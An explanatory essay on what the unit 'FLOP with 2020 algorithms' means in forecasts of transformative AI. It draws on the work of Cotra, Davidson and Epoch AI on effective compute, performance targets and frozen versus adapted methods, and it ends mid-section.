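# What "FLOP with 2020 algorithms" means in AI forecasting

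## Why forecasts count AI training in "FLOP with 2020 algorithms"

"FLOP with 2020 algorithms" is a unit of computation used in forecasts of when very powerful AI will arrive. An estimate that such a system would take 10^34 FLOP with 2020 algorithms means, roughly, that developers using only the methods of 2020 would need 10^34 arithmetic operations to produce it. The figure is hypothetical, and nobody has ever run a calculation that large. The forecaster then adjusts it for improvements in methods since 2020. Other forecasts use the same unit with a later year, such as 2023.

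### Training runs, FLOP and transformative AI

Developers build a modern AI system by training a neural network, a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers (its parameters). They change those numbers little by little as the network works through examples, instead of writing out step by step what the system should do. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* describes training as a massive amount of trial and error: a voice-recognition system guesses what a recorded speaker said, receives the right answer, and repeats this millions of times. A training run is one such process from start to finish. Bigger networks take more computation to adjust at each example, and Karnofsky adds that tasks which take longer to attempt also take more computation to learn.

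A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. It measures an amount of work, whereas FLOP per second measures speed. The researcher Ajeya Cotra, whose work made the 2020 unit familiar, estimates that the human brain runs at about 10^15 FLOP per second, which adds up to about 10^24 FLOP over thirty years of growing up. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on Cotra's forecast. A training run of 10^34 FLOP would use as much computation as a hundred billion GPT-3 runs.

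"Algorithms" here includes the design of the network, the rule for adjusting its parameters, and any other know-how that changes how much a developer gets out of a given amount of computation. "Software" is a common synonym in this literature. "2020 algorithms" means the state of the art in all of these in 2020.

Transformative AI is AI whose effect on the world would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Cotra told Filan (2021) that *Forecasting Transformative AI* makes this concrete through economic growth, with the world economy doubling every two and a half years instead of about every twenty-five, as it does now. This definition doesn't specify what the AI looks like, so a forecaster can't tell from it what computation to estimate. Cotra therefore narrows the target to a "transformative model", a single trained model that would have this effect if people ran many copies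 of it everywhere. A single model has a single training run, and the computation that run requires can be measured in FLOP.

### Computation needed and computation affordable

The forecasting method compares the computation that a transformative model needs with the computation that some developer could afford in a given year. The forecast date is the year in which the affordable amount reaches the needed amount. Cotra treats this date only as a proxy for the arrival of transformative AI. It could come earlier, for example through a collection of specialised models, or later, if developers had the computation but lacked suitable data.

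In the interview with Filan, Cotra recalls forecasts from the 1990s, by Ray Kurzweil and others, that human-level AI would arrive when a computer as powerful as a brain became cheap, say $1,000 or $10,000. She objects that people could have a computer able to run the right program without knowing how to find that program. Training is the search for it, so she estimates how much computation training would take.

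AI also depends on data and algorithms, but forecasts focus on computation partly because it can be counted in a standard unit. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, pointed out in its 2022 summary of Cotra's report that data and algorithms have no such unit. The summary also argues that computation is the main bottleneck, since many of the techniques behind recent successes were decades old and became competitive only when researchers had enough computation to run them at scale.

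The gap between need and means was enormous when these forecasts began. Karnofsky, writing in 2021, put the price of training a model ten times the size of a human brain on the hardest human tasks at around a million trillion dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world. Cotra expected three trends to close the gap, and Epoch AI gives her assumptions for each:

- The price of computation halves about every two and a half years.
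- Spending on the largest run doubles every two years after 2025, up to a ceiling of 1% of the largest country's GDP.
- Algorithmic efficiency doubles every two to three years.

### Why the methods carry a date

Cheaper chips and larger budgets let a developer buy more FLOP, while better algorithms let the developer achieve more with each one. A statement like "transformative AI needs 10^34 FLOP" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the algorithms.

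Hernandez and Brown, whose 2020 measurements Cotra used, counted the FLOP that later image classifiers needed to match the accuracy AlexNet reached in 2012. The best classifier of 2019 needed about 44 times fewer than AlexNet. An estimate of the FLOP needed to reach that accuracy therefore has to specify which methods are used.

Progress at the frontier appears to have been faster than that. Astral Codex Ten cites an estimate, based on Epoch AI's data, that algorithms have recently become about 3 times more efficient each year. If that pace had held from 2020 to 2026, one FLOP in 2026 would accomplish as much as about 700 did in 2020. An undated compute requirement written in 2020 would now be too high by the same factor.

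Economists adjust for inflation by quoting prices in the dollars of a fixed year. "FLOP with 2020 algorithms" does the same for computation, with 2020 as the base year. The parallel is imperfect because a price index compares the prices of goods that people bought in both years, and no transformative model existed in 2020.

### One identity and two ways of keeping the account

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, writes the relation as an identity:

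effective compute = software × physical compute

Physical compute is the number of FLOP that a training run performs. Software is the number of times more efficient current methods are than those of the base year, so it equals 1 in the base year. Effective compute is the product of the two, measured in base-year FLOP. In Davidson's example, one FLOP with 2025 software may be worth ten FLOP with 2020 software. Epoch AI's 2023 forecasting model uses the same quantity, defining effective FLOP as the physical FLOP that a given level of performance would require if algorithms did not improve.

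Suppose R is the training requirement in base-year FLOP, P is the physical compute of some later run, and S is the software level at that time. The run is large enough when S × P is at least R, or equivalently when P is at least R / S. A forecaster can therefore treat better software as either reducing the requirement or increasing the effective supply of compute. Davidson presents the two descriptions as equivalent.

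Suppose the requirement is 10^34 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Some years later, a developer does a training run of 10^29 physical FLOP, using algorithms 1,000 times more efficient than those of 2020.

| | Requirement | Supply | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The requirement shrinks | 10^34 / 10^3 = 10^31 physical FLOP | 10^29 physical FLOP | factor of 100 |
| The supply grows | 10^34 effective FLOP | 10^29 × 10^3 = 10^32 effective FLOP | factor of 100 |

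Software progress should not be counted twice. Comparing the reduced requirement of 10^31 FLOP with the increased supply of 10^32 would make the run look ten times larger than necessary. Leaving software progress out is just as bad, because comparing 10^29 with 10^34 makes the run look 100,000 times too small.

The two accounts match exactly only if S is the same at every level of performance. If the newer methods save a factor of 1,000 at the level this run reaches but a factor of 10,000 at the transformative level, the shrunken requirement is 10^30 physical FLOP, and the run is short by a factor of 10. Its effective compute is still 10^32 FLOP, which is short by a factor of 100. The run is too small on both accounts, and which shortfall matters depends on whether the developer plans to scale up the new methods or the old ones.

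With a single S, the unit lets a forecaster estimate the requirement separately from the speed of progress towards it. Davidson splits effective compute in the largest training run into three factors (software, FLOP per dollar and dollars spent), so their growth rates add. In Epoch AI's model, which has the same structure, transformative AI counts as achievable in the first year in which the product of the three exceeds the requirement.

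That separation later made it possible to see where the early forecasts had gone wrong. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and the price of computation but expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, where the later estimate is 200%. Physical compute in the largest runs grew 3.6-fold a year, and adding the software gain brings the growth in effective compute to about 10.7-fold. The two forecasters had expected effective compute to grow only 3.6-fold a year. In the invented case, the remaining factor of 100 would take about two years to close at the faster rate and about three and a half at the slower one. When John Crox, who compiled the comparison in 2025, put the newer growth figures into Davidson's model, its date for human-level AI moved to 2030. The exercise kept the original compute requirement and did not test it.

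### Where the unit came from

The 2020 in the phrase comes from Cotra (2020), *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a work-in-progress report on transformative AI (TAI) for Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. Its third part assembles a "2020 training FLOP requirements distribution", which assigns probabilities to possible training requirements. In the interview with Filan, Cotra said that the distribution covers about 22 orders of magnitude. The hypotheses she weighted most heavily start from the size of the human brain and have median requirements between about 10^31 and 10^38 FLOP. She described the model size she had in mind as what it would take "if we had to do it in 2020", with improvement continuing from there.

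Davidson's 2023 report, also for Open Philanthropy, put the unit to a new use: estimating takeoff speed, the time between AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks (weighted by their economic value in 2020) and AI that could do all of them. Davidson measures the gap between those two points in effective compute. His best guess is four orders of magnitude, though he considers one to eight plausible. He used Cotra's distribution of requirements unchanged for the endpoint, but his median date was 2043, ten years earlier than hers, because his model allowed for larger spending and for AI that speeds up AI research. Both forecasts therefore rest on the same hypothetical compute requirements for 2020 algorithms, and any ambiguity about what those requirements mean affects both.

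In its model of the same year, Epoch AI moved the base year to 2023 and derived the requirement differently, by extrapolating how language model performance improves with scale. According to a note to the model, the requirement is in effective FLOP because it refers to 2023 algorithms. For the same target, a requirement should be smaller in 2023 FLOP than in 2020 FLOP, so one figure must be converted before the two can be compared.

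### The phrase as a full sentence

Written out in full, "transformative AI requires N FLOP with 2020 algorithms" comes to something like this:

> If developers had kept using 2020 training methods, with unlimited computation and enough suitable data, the smallest training run that produced a system capable of transforming the world would have taken N FLOP.

The clause about data is easy to overlook. Davidson says one limit of his framework is that it models software and computation as inputs but leaves out data and training environments. Karnofsky notes that arranging enormous numbers of practice attempts at a task like scientific research may be prohibitively difficult, even for a developer who could pay for the computation.

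"Capable of transforming the world" doesn't specify what the AI must be able to do. Cotra means a model somewhat less capable overall than a human worker that would set off the growth she describes if introduced into today's economy. Davidson requires AI that can do essentially every cognitive task as well as a human professional. The two standards may therefore require different amounts of training computation.

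"The training methods of 2020" is also vague. It could mean the exact procedures used that year, run on more chips. Davidson uses it more loosely, giving the experts of 2020 roughly two to five years to experiment with the larger amount of computation and design a training run around it.

The phrase "would have taken N FLOP" presupposes that such a number exists. Davidson explicitly assumes that some amount of computation would have been enough with the ideas of 2020, and that later progress only reduces that amount. The first assumption can be disputed. Karnofsky reports a common objection that no model built with modern methods can learn everything a human does, no matter how large it is or how long it trains. He replies that this may be correct but that he would not bet on it.

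If the objection holds and no amount of compute would be enough to train transformative AI with 2020 methods, the identity would imply that transformative AI never arrives, even if somebody invents a new method and trains it with 10^30 FLOP. This is because no finite software multiplier can make an infinite requirement finite. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten reproduces, Cotra distinguishes steady efficiency gains from breakthroughs that would bring the difficulty of training a transformative model down from "astronomically large" or "impossible" to "broadly feasible". Her distribution also assigns a 10% probability to the true requirement being well above all her biological estimates. As Epoch AI describes it, that 10% does not distinguish between an enormous requirement and the case where no amount of compute would be enough.

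## Fixing the performance that the computation must buy

A training requirement is the amount of computation needed to reach some level of ability, so it is undefined until the forecaster states the level. For image classifiers the level was AlexNet's accuracy, but transformative AI has no such score. The choice of level greatly affects the requirement. In Davidson's best-guess scenario, AI that can readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks requires 10^32 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and AI that can perform all of them requires 10^36 FLOP.

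### Effects, tasks and text

Cotra's performance target, the level of ability the computation must be enough to reach, is a transformative model, which she defines by its effect on economic growth. Nobody can test a newly trained model for that, so in the interview with Filan she pictures a "virtual human", a system that can do a remote worker's job about as well, as cheaply and as quickly as a person. She thinks this would be enough to transform the economy and slightly more than necessary, since a real system could lack some human abilities and make up for it by outperforming people at other tasks.

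Cotra judges only roughly how the performance target affects the model's size. Because the model needn't match a person at everything, she starts about a factor of ten below the computation of a human brain. She then adds a couple of orders of magnitude because human designs tend to be less efficient than evolved ones, and ends at ten times the brain. Epoch AI's 2022 summary suspects that she would have used the same biological comparisons under somewhat different definitions of transformative AI. If so, small changes to the definition would hardly affect her size estimate.

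Cotra's estimate depends far more on which abilities the model has to learn. Those abilities affect the effective horizon length, which is roughly how much a model must do before its trainers can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. A model that answers customer-service calls gets useful feedback within minutes, and she thinks models trained on such short problems could automate or greatly speed up more than 5% of paid work. Transforming the economy might also take abilities that evolution shaped over generations of many years, and training for those might need feedback over years. Longer horizons take more computation, which is why her medians range from 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP. She calls the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty.

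Davidson replaces the effect on the economy with a list of tasks. In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, a cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that the human brain does, so the list includes a plumber diagnosing a leak but not turning the wrench. Each task is weighted by the share of all pay in 2020 that people earned doing it. AI can "readily" perform a task if organisations would profit from adapting their work to use AI for it and could finish adapting within a year.

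This is more concrete than a growth rate, though Davidson admits that there is no straightforward way to measure the share of tasks AI can perform. New tasks also keep appearing, and whether AI can do one may depend on whether neighbouring tasks have already been automated. The 2020 weights determine what counts as 20% of tasks, but they don't matter at 100%, where the compute requirement is that of the hardest task. If 2020 methods can't do one of the tasks at any scale, the requirement for all tasks is infinite, but the requirement for nearly all may be finite. Davidson writes "virtually all", which doesn't specify how many tasks can be left out. When he compares his forecast with Cotra's, he assumes that his target takes ten times more effective compute than hers.

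Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, set a performance target that can be related directly to a model's training results. Their method, which Epoch AI calls the Direct Approach, asks how much text a judge must read to tell reliably whether a model or a human expert wrote it. They call this length the model's k-performance and measure it in tokens (words or pieces of words). They assume that indistinguishability implies competence, so if a judge can't tell a model's mathematics papers from a mathematician's, the model must be at least as good at mathematics.

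The calculation starts from prediction loss. Language models learn by predicting the next token, and the loss measures how surprising the actual next token is to the model on average. Part of the loss is irreducible, because even a perfect predictor can't know what a person will write next. The remainder, D, measures how far the model's text differs from human text. It also equals the average evidence per token that an ideal judge, who knows both sources exactly, gains about which one is writing. If the judge wants confidence γ and is s times slower than the ideal judge at drawing conclusions, then approximately

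k ≈ s × ln(γ / (1 − γ)) / D

This leaves out a correction for judges who stop at the wrong verdict. If D is 0.01 and the judge wants to be 90% sure, the logarithm is about 2.2, so an ideal judge needs about 220 tokens. Epoch AI's median guess is that a human judge is 53 times slower and would therefore need about 11,700 tokens, roughly the length of two scientific papers.

Liu observes in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* that halving the reducible loss doubles the time the judge needs. But the loss falls very slowly with scale. With the central values that Epoch AI takes from a published scaling law, it varies roughly inversely with the 0.15 power of training computation, so making the indistinguishable passage ten times longer takes about three million times more FLOP. Epoch AI's default range for the required length is 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, anchored to the length of a scientific paper.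 Under the same formula, before Epoch AI's later adjustments, the two ends of that range are about 13 orders of magnitude apart in computation. Varying the judge's slowness from its 15th to its 85th percentile adds nearly ten more. Both ranges come from an internal poll at Epoch AI, which calls the slowness perhaps the most subjective parameter in the model.

The Direct Approach's definition is exact, but it depends on two numbers that are only loosely known, the judge's slowness and the passage length. Barnett and Besiroglu propose measuring the slowness with an experiment in which volunteers uncover a text word by word and stop when they are 90% sure of its source. The passage length is harder to settle because it differs between kinds of work. Someone must also decide what the judge may do, because a judge who reruns a paper's experiments sets a much higher standard than one who only reads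 the paper.

Indistinguishability from a human can also be too high a standard. A program can play excellent Go in a style no one would mistake for a human's, so the method gives an upper bound on the computation required. If the target were perfect imitation, the requirement would be infinite, because under this scaling law the loss approaches its floor but never reaches it. The infinity results from the choice of target, since a model could be doing most of the world's work well short of perfect imitation.

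### From prediction loss to useful work

Researchers compare training methods by what they can measure, usually the loss or the score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions), but forecasters want to know what work a model can do. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* (2023) says the main difficulty in automating intellectual labour is getting a machine to "think reliably over long sequences", meaning to reason coherently to a true and relevant conclusion over the length of a real task. The essay acknowledges that this description is imprecise, and uses the judge's test as a stand-in that can be calculated.

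There is evidence that the stand-in tracks some kinds of performance. According to the same essay, the researcher David Owen found in 2023 that the loss predicted by scaling laws accounts well for scores on most of the tasks he examined, and that averages over broad collections of tasks improve smoothly with scale. But the essay also says there was no data on how AI was improving at the vast majority of tasks in the economy. Benchmark questions are mostly short, and small differences in reliability matter more on long tasks. If a job takes 100 steps and one uncorrected mistake ruins it, a system that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes about 37% of such jobs, compared with about 90% for a system that gets each step right 99.9% of the time.

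The loss is an average over every token, and most tokens have nothing to do with whether a long piece of work succeeds. Two methods can therefore have the same loss while one makes its errors in harmless places. Suppose an old method needs 10^26 FLOP to reach a certain loss and a new one needs 10^25. The savings ratio, which is the old method's computation divided by the new one's for the same performance, is 10. Now suppose that at this loss the old method finishes 37% of 100-step jobs and the new one finishes 90%, and that the old method would need 10^28 FLOP to finish 90%. At equal usefulness, the savings ratio is 1,000.

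Savings measured on one narrow task, however, tend to overstate general progress. Epoch AI points out that researchers can improve a score on ImageNet, a standard set of pictures for testing image classifiers, either with better general learning methods or with tricks that help only on ImageNet. A forecaster who divides the computation required for transformative work by a savings ratio measured at equal loss is assuming that better algorithms reduce that requirement by the same ratio.

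### Computation at run time

A developer can often get the same performance from a model by using less computation to train it and more to run it. The model can produce many candidate answers and keep the best, or write out long working before it answers, as reasoning models do. Davidson imagines that AI that fully matches people requires a 10^36 FLOP training run, but the developer stops at 10^34. He suggests that the weaker system, given enough computation to run 100 billion copies of the fully capable one, might produce as much as 1 billion of those copies would. The developer would then need 100 times more computation to get the same output, in exchange for a training run 100 times smaller. Davidson only supposes this one-for-one exchange, and the real rate could differ between tasks and methods.

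Without a limit on run time, the minimum training requirement can become meaningless. If a computer can check whether an answer is right, a program can try every possible answer. This takes no training, but for any interesting problem it takes more computation to run than anyone will ever have.

Cotra requires her virtual human to be about as cheap and quick as a worker. She assumes that a transformative model would make 0.1 to 10 passes through the network per second, to match how fast people speak, read and react, and would use about 10^16 FLOP per second, or about 3 × 10^20 FLOP in an eight-hour day. Davidson leaves cost out of his definition of performing a task. He expected AI to do a task more cheaply than people soon after it could do it at all, since a chip that did 10^14 FLOP per second rented for about $1 an hour when he wrote, which put the computation of a human brain at about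 $10 an hour. He grants that the first systems able to do a valuable task may be very expensive to run. The Direct Approach has no term for run time.

The omission matters when a forecaster compares methods. In an invented example, the task is to complete a day's programming work correctly 80% of the time, and two training methods make different use of thinking time. The table gives the training computation each needs.

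| Run-time budget per task | Old method | New method | Savings ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 10^28 FLOP | 0.1 |
| 10^17 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 1 |
| 10^19 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10 |

With a hundred times more thinking, the old method needs a tenth as much training computation, and the new method needs a hundredth as much. At the smallest amount of thinking, the old method needs ten times less training computation than the new one, and at the largest amount it needs ten times more. The task and success rate are the same in every row, so fixing performance doesn't determine which method is better.

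A developer who pays for both training and running also has to know how many tasks there will be. With a billion tasks, the middle budget uses the least computation, at 10^26 FLOP for training and another 10^26 for running, and the two methods tie. Davidson separates AI that can perform a task, which one running copy is enough to show, from AI that can automate it, which takes enough copies to replace everyone who does the work. A training requirement alone covers only the ability to perform the task.

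### Writing the target down

A target that gives a definite number could look like this, with invented figures:

> Given 1,000 programming jobs that each take a professional about a day, the system completes at least 80% to the client's satisfaction. It has a web browser and a code editor, gets no human help, and uses at most 10^20 FLOP per job.

The task set must be a fixed, dated list because the economy's tasks change. Davidson's list consists of the smallest subtasks, so that AI can't perform only part of one. The drawback is that the success rate for a whole job depends on how reliably the system combines the subtasks.

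Of the four parts, the published targets are vaguest about the success rate. "As well as a human professional" implies a rate without giving it, and the 90% in the Direct Approach is the judge's confidence, which is not directly related to how often the work is right. The success rate could greatly affect how much computation is needed. In the 100-step job, going from 37% to 90% success means cutting the errors per step by a factor of ten. Depending on the scaling curve (the relation between a method's training computation and its performance), that could take slightly more computation or vastly more.

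Human help can reduce the performance a model needs. In Cotra's customer-service example, a model that handles nine calls in ten is useful if a human can step in when a call goes badly. Without that help, it might have to handle 99 in 100. Davidson's "readily" also allows for help, since it gives an organisation up to a year to rearrange its work around the AI.

A forecaster whose target is a list of programming jobs still has to argue that a system that met it would transform the world. The easier a target is to test, the longer that argument usually becomes. Cotra's definition needs no such argument, but it can't be tested in advance.

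The definition also needs a cutoff date for the tools the system can use. If a system trained with 2020 methods can use any software available today, it can query a newer AI model and pass along the answer, so reaching the target with 2020 methods would take almost no computation.

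## Deciding what counts as a 2020 algorithm

A system's training methods need a cutoff date, as its tools do. The phrase "with 2020 algorithms" suggests one but doesn't specify whether researchers may improve the 2020 methods once they have far more computation than anyone had that year. Some forecasters allow such improvements and others don't, and their estimates of the computation required could differ by orders of magnitude as a result.

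### Methods frozen and methods adapted

Like Cotra, Davidson allows two to five years for experiments. Cotra asks whether researchers in 2020 could design one proposed network "given ~2-5 years of trying". She also considers whether stochastic gradient descent, the usual rule for adjusting a network's parameters, might fail at very large scale, and lets researchers replace it with anything they could design in a few years. On this adaptation reading, "2020 algorithms" means whatever researchers in 2020 would develop after a few years with the larger amount of computation.

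On the frozen reading, "2020 algorithms" means the methods of 2020 exactly as they stood. Epoch AI's definition of effective FLOP fits this reading because it assumes that algorithms do not improve, which rules out any adaptation.

Summaries can change how readers understand an estimate. Epoch AI's 2022 summary restates Cotra's question as how much compute a transformative model would need with 2020 architectures and algorithms, and leaves out the years researchers would get to work out how to train it. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, which compares forecasters' answers with her inputs, describes the estimate in terms of architectures "available in 2020". A reader who knows the number only from these descriptions would reasonably assume that the methods are fixed as of 2020.

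Cotra's calculations also seem to allow for less algorithmic progress than her definition does. Her most heavily weighted hypotheses scale up 2020 network designs, such as the transformer behind GPT-3, and keep the 1 to 100 FLOP that existing networks perform per parameter in each pass. She does allow for a little ingenuity, though. Because a model with fewer parameters needs less data, she expects researchers to try to get more computation out of each parameter, so she leans towards smaller parameter counts. If two to five years of work would yield much more than this, her medians are too high by her own definition.

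### Sorting the components

Neither definition comes with a list of the parts it covers. Applied to the main components of a training run, they give roughly this:

| Component | Frozen reading | Adaptation reading |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture (the network's design) | Designs known in 2020, made larger | Also new designs that 2020 researchers could work out in the time |
| Balance between model size and data | The balance developers used in 2020 | The best balance that experiments would reveal |
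| Optimiser and settings | The optimisers of 2020, with the rules of 2020 for choosing settings | Retuned settings, possibly a new optimiser |
| Training data and practice environments | The kinds in use in 2020 | Whatever researchers could collect or build in the time |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | The techniques of 2020, as developers then practised them | The same techniques, developed further |
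| Prompting and tools | Prompts with a few worked examples, and the tools of 2020 | Also techniques people would find by using the new model |

Nobody can apply the frozen reading literally, as the optimiser row shows. An optimiser is the rule for adjusting the parameters, and developers tune its settings, such as the size of each adjustment, by experiment. A run of 10^34 FLOP would be more than ten billion times larger than GPT-3's, so nobody in 2020 had settings for it. Cotra notes another engineering problem. Training with feedback over years would take too long at human speed, so it would need thousands of passes through the network per second. A forecaster who freezes the methods must still allow some engineering and say where engineering ends and research begins.

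Which architectures count as 2020 algorithms depends on whether "2020" covers everything researchers had published or only what most developers used. GShard, a mixture-of-experts model published in 2020, uses only a small fraction of its parameters in each pass. It qualifies by publication date, but Cotra treats it as an exception to the usual pattern.

Fine-tuning (further training on examples of one kind of work) and reinforcement learning (training by reward) both existed in 2020. That July, Cotra sketched how a developer might automate customer-service calls. The developer trains a model on internet text and fine-tunes it to predict what representatives say in recorded calls. People then rate the model's calls, a second network learns to predict the ratings, and its predictions are used as the reward. She also described training a model on short steps of reasoning, chaining many steps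 into one long deliberation, and training the model to produce the conclusion directly. DeepMind's game-playing system AlphaZero had learned in much the same way.

But she thought that these techniques, though already known as ideas in 2020, would take a lot of infrastructure and know-how to use fully. She found it more plausible that they would cut the effective horizon to a few minutes in 2030 or 2040 than in 2020. Her median requirement for horizons of seconds or minutes is seven orders of magnitude lower than for horizons of around a year, so the estimate depends heavily on when the know-how arrives. The years allowed for adaptation end between 2022 and 2025.

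Prompting is hard to date because it happens after training. Davidson cites an OpenAI result in which having a model write 100 solutions to a maths problem and then picking the one judged best helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. Someone could discover a technique like this years after the training run and get much more out of the same model. Davidson's framework would count that as software progress, because it represents all algorithmic progress as more effective compute per FLOP. On the adaptation reading, researchers given several years to experiment with large models would probably have found the technique, so it would count as a 2020 method.

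### The Chinchilla rule

A developer with a fixed amount of computation has to divide it between a larger model and more text, since the cost of a run is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, N, times the number of tokens, T. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues published a scaling law that makes the trade-off calculable. With the central exponents that Epoch AI uses, it is

loss = floor + A / N^0.34 + B / T^0.28

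The floor is the irreducible loss, and A and B are constants. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the text grows. A developer who only enlarges the model gains less and less, because the third term stays the same. For a fixed product N × T, the loss is lowest when 0.34 times the second term equals 0.28 times the third, so each doubling of the model should come with about 2.3 times as much text. This is the Chinchilla rule, named after a model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained. It implied that developers had been building models too large for the text they used.

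The rule changes how computation is divided between model size and training text, without a new architecture or optimiser. Under the frozen reading, it counts as later progress because a developer in 2020 would have kept the old balance. Under the adaptation reading, it counts as a 2020 method because a team in 2020 could have started at once on the many small training runs, with different amounts of text, needed to find it. A team about to use 10^34 FLOP would have had a strong reason to do so. The researchers who found the rule took about two years and had far less computation.

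In one worked example, Cotra assumes that a model with P parameters needs 1,700 × P^0.8 data points. That is about 11 per parameter for a model with 10^11 parameters, but only about 2 for the 3 × 10^14 parameters she expects of a transformative model. Under the Chinchilla rule, the amount of text per parameter rises with model size. The two rules don't measure quite the same thing, since one of her data points can be much longer than a token. Still, a forecaster who accepts the Chinchilla rule as a 2020 method should revisit her extrapolation, because dividing the final number by an efficiency gain may not be enough.

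*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) made this kind of correction for real models. The paper related training computation to time horizon, the research organisation METR's measure of the length of software task that AI can complete half the time. Meta had trained all three sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the largest had little text for its size. For each model, the paper used the Chinchilla formula to replace the actual computation with the least that could have reached the same loss. A single trend across the Llama and Qwen 2.5 models then accounted for 95% of the variation in time horizon, up from 91%. The adaptation reading calls for the same substitution in a hypothetical 2020 run.

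Whichever reading a forecaster chooses for the requirement, the software multiplier must use the same baseline. As an invented example, suppose the frozen requirement is 3 × 10^34 FLOP and the better balance alone saves a factor of 3, so the adaptation requirement is 10^34 FLOP. Suppose also that software has improved 30-fold since 2020, including the better balance. Today's requirement is then 3 × 10^34 / 30 = 10^33 physical FLOP. Dividing the adaptation requirement by 30 would give about 3 × 10^32, which is too low because it counts the better balance twice.

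Davidson's framework could count some algorithmic progress twice. His requirement already includes what experts would learn in two to five years, but his software level starts at 1 in the base year and rises from there. If software efficiency doubles every 2.5 years, as he assumes, the overlap is at most a factor of about 2 to 4, which is small compared with the other uncertainties. If it triples every year, the rate Astral Codex Ten cites, the overlap could be a factor of 9 to 243. The true overlap is probably smaller, because some of what the experts would learn concerns problems that appear only at enormous scale, and measurements on the models available at the time would miss those gains.

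### What researchers could have designed

The meaning of the genome anchor, one of Cotra's six hypotheses, depends on what counts as a 2020 method. The hypothesis starts from the idea that evolution searched through genomes rather than directly through possible brains. Genomes hold only about 750 million bytes of information, yet they code for large brains. So a transformative model might need as much computation to run as a large network but have only about 750 million parameters to learn. Since Cotra derives the amount of training data from the number of parameters, such a model would need far less data than an ordinary network that uses the same computation to run.

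She offers two interpretations. The first is that researchers in 2020 could have designed such a network in two to five years. Each parameter would do millions of operations per step instead of the usual 1 to 100, and no network like that existed, so this interpretation works only if the researchers may adapt their methods. The second is that they train an ordinary network, and the size of the genome only indicates how much of the training data needs feedback over long periods. This interpretation works even if their methods are frozen. The FLOP estimate is the same for both.

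Cotra is quite sceptical that researchers could have designed the compact network quickly. Designing an ordinary network takes little understanding of how brains work, whereas cutting its parameters by a factor of more than a million would take much more specific knowledge. If such designs were easy to find, researchers would already have used them to save large amounts of computation on language and games. Even with the right design, gradient descent might not find a good model.

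She is also somewhat sceptical of the version that uses an ordinary network, partly because of a calculation about mice, whose genomes are about as large as ours. She supposes that a model with a tenth of a mouse brain's computation could learn new video games as quickly as people do. If the training cost depended on the size of the genome, such a model would have cost between $2 million and $3 million, compared with about $200 million if it depended on the size of the full network. Nobody had produced one by 2020 despite various attempts. She counts this as substantial evidence against the hypothesis and gives it 10%.

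The model's absence is good evidence that no such technique was available in 2020, which is what matters for frozen methods. It is weaker evidence about adapted methods, which include what researchers would have found in several years with vastly more computation for testing candidates.

### Methods depend on the computation available

Under the frozen reading, a forecaster imagines that the researchers of 2020 receive 10^35 FLOP and learn nothing from using it. Real researchers discover methods largely by running experiments. Davidson treats physical compute for experiments as an input to software research, alongside labour, and thinks a shortage of it could hold back progress.

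Whitfill and colleagues go further and treat experimental compute as the only input. If S is the software level and E the computation that goes into experiments, their model is

dS/dt ∝ S^(1−β) × E^λ

The exponent λ sets how strongly experiments speed up research, and β sets how much harder further improvement becomes as methods get better. When experimental compute, E, grows steadily, the growth rate of the methods' efficiency, S, settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. Algorithms improve by an estimated 3.5-fold a year. If experimental compute has grown about as fast as the compute used in the largest training runs, at 3.6-fold a year, then λ/β is close to 1. In the long run, ten times more experimental compute would then make methods about ten times more efficient. An appendix adds human labour to the model. If labour carried half the weight and the number of researchers stayed the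 same, ten times more experimental compute would make methods only about three times more efficient.

The evidence for any particular ratio is thin. Whitfill and colleagues call the compute-only assumption contestable. OpenAI's research computation and the time horizon of its models both grew exponentially from about 2019 to 2025, but if the number of researchers grew at a similar rate, a model of progress that includes labour gives the same equation as one that doesn't. The Llama and Qwen comparison doesn't test how new algorithms depend on experiments, because it holds each family's algorithms fixed and measures how ability rises with training computation. In Whitfill and colleagues' forecast, progress in methods slows when growth in computation slows. Under OpenAI's own spending projections, the forecast date for AI that can do month-long tasks with a 50% success rate is 2033 instead of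 2029.

If methods depend on computation at all, the adaptation requirement refers to itself. It is the smallest N for which researchers who have N FLOP to experiment with could design a successful run of N FLOP. Suppose the frozen requirement is 10^36 and that adaptation makes methods more efficient by a factor of (N / 10^23)^e, where 10^23 is the order of magnitude of GPT-3's run. Then

N = 10^36 / (N / 10^23)^e

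Solving for N gives about 7 × 10^34 FLOP if e is 0.1, 5 × 10^31 if e is 0.5, and 3 × 10^29 if e is 1. The formula is invented, and a relationship based on a few years of data can't be relied on over so many orders of magnitude. But any positive e makes the adaptation requirement lower than the frozen one. Nobody has measured e for an increase of this size.

The number of years researchers are given also matters. If efficiency triples each year, researchers who have five years end up with methods 27 times more efficient than those who have two. With unlimited time, they could discover everything that later researchers did, and the date 2020 would no longer mean anything. The frozen reading avoids these problems by stipulating that algorithms stay fixed, but nobody can check it by asking what the researchers of 2020 would have done.

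### Granting the data and the environments

Cotra assumes in her estimate that researchers have "the requisite data and environments", where environments are the simulated worlds or sets of tasks in which a model practises. She doesn't claim that anyone had these in 2020. Assuming them lets her estimate how much computation would be enough without also forecasting the supply of other inputs.

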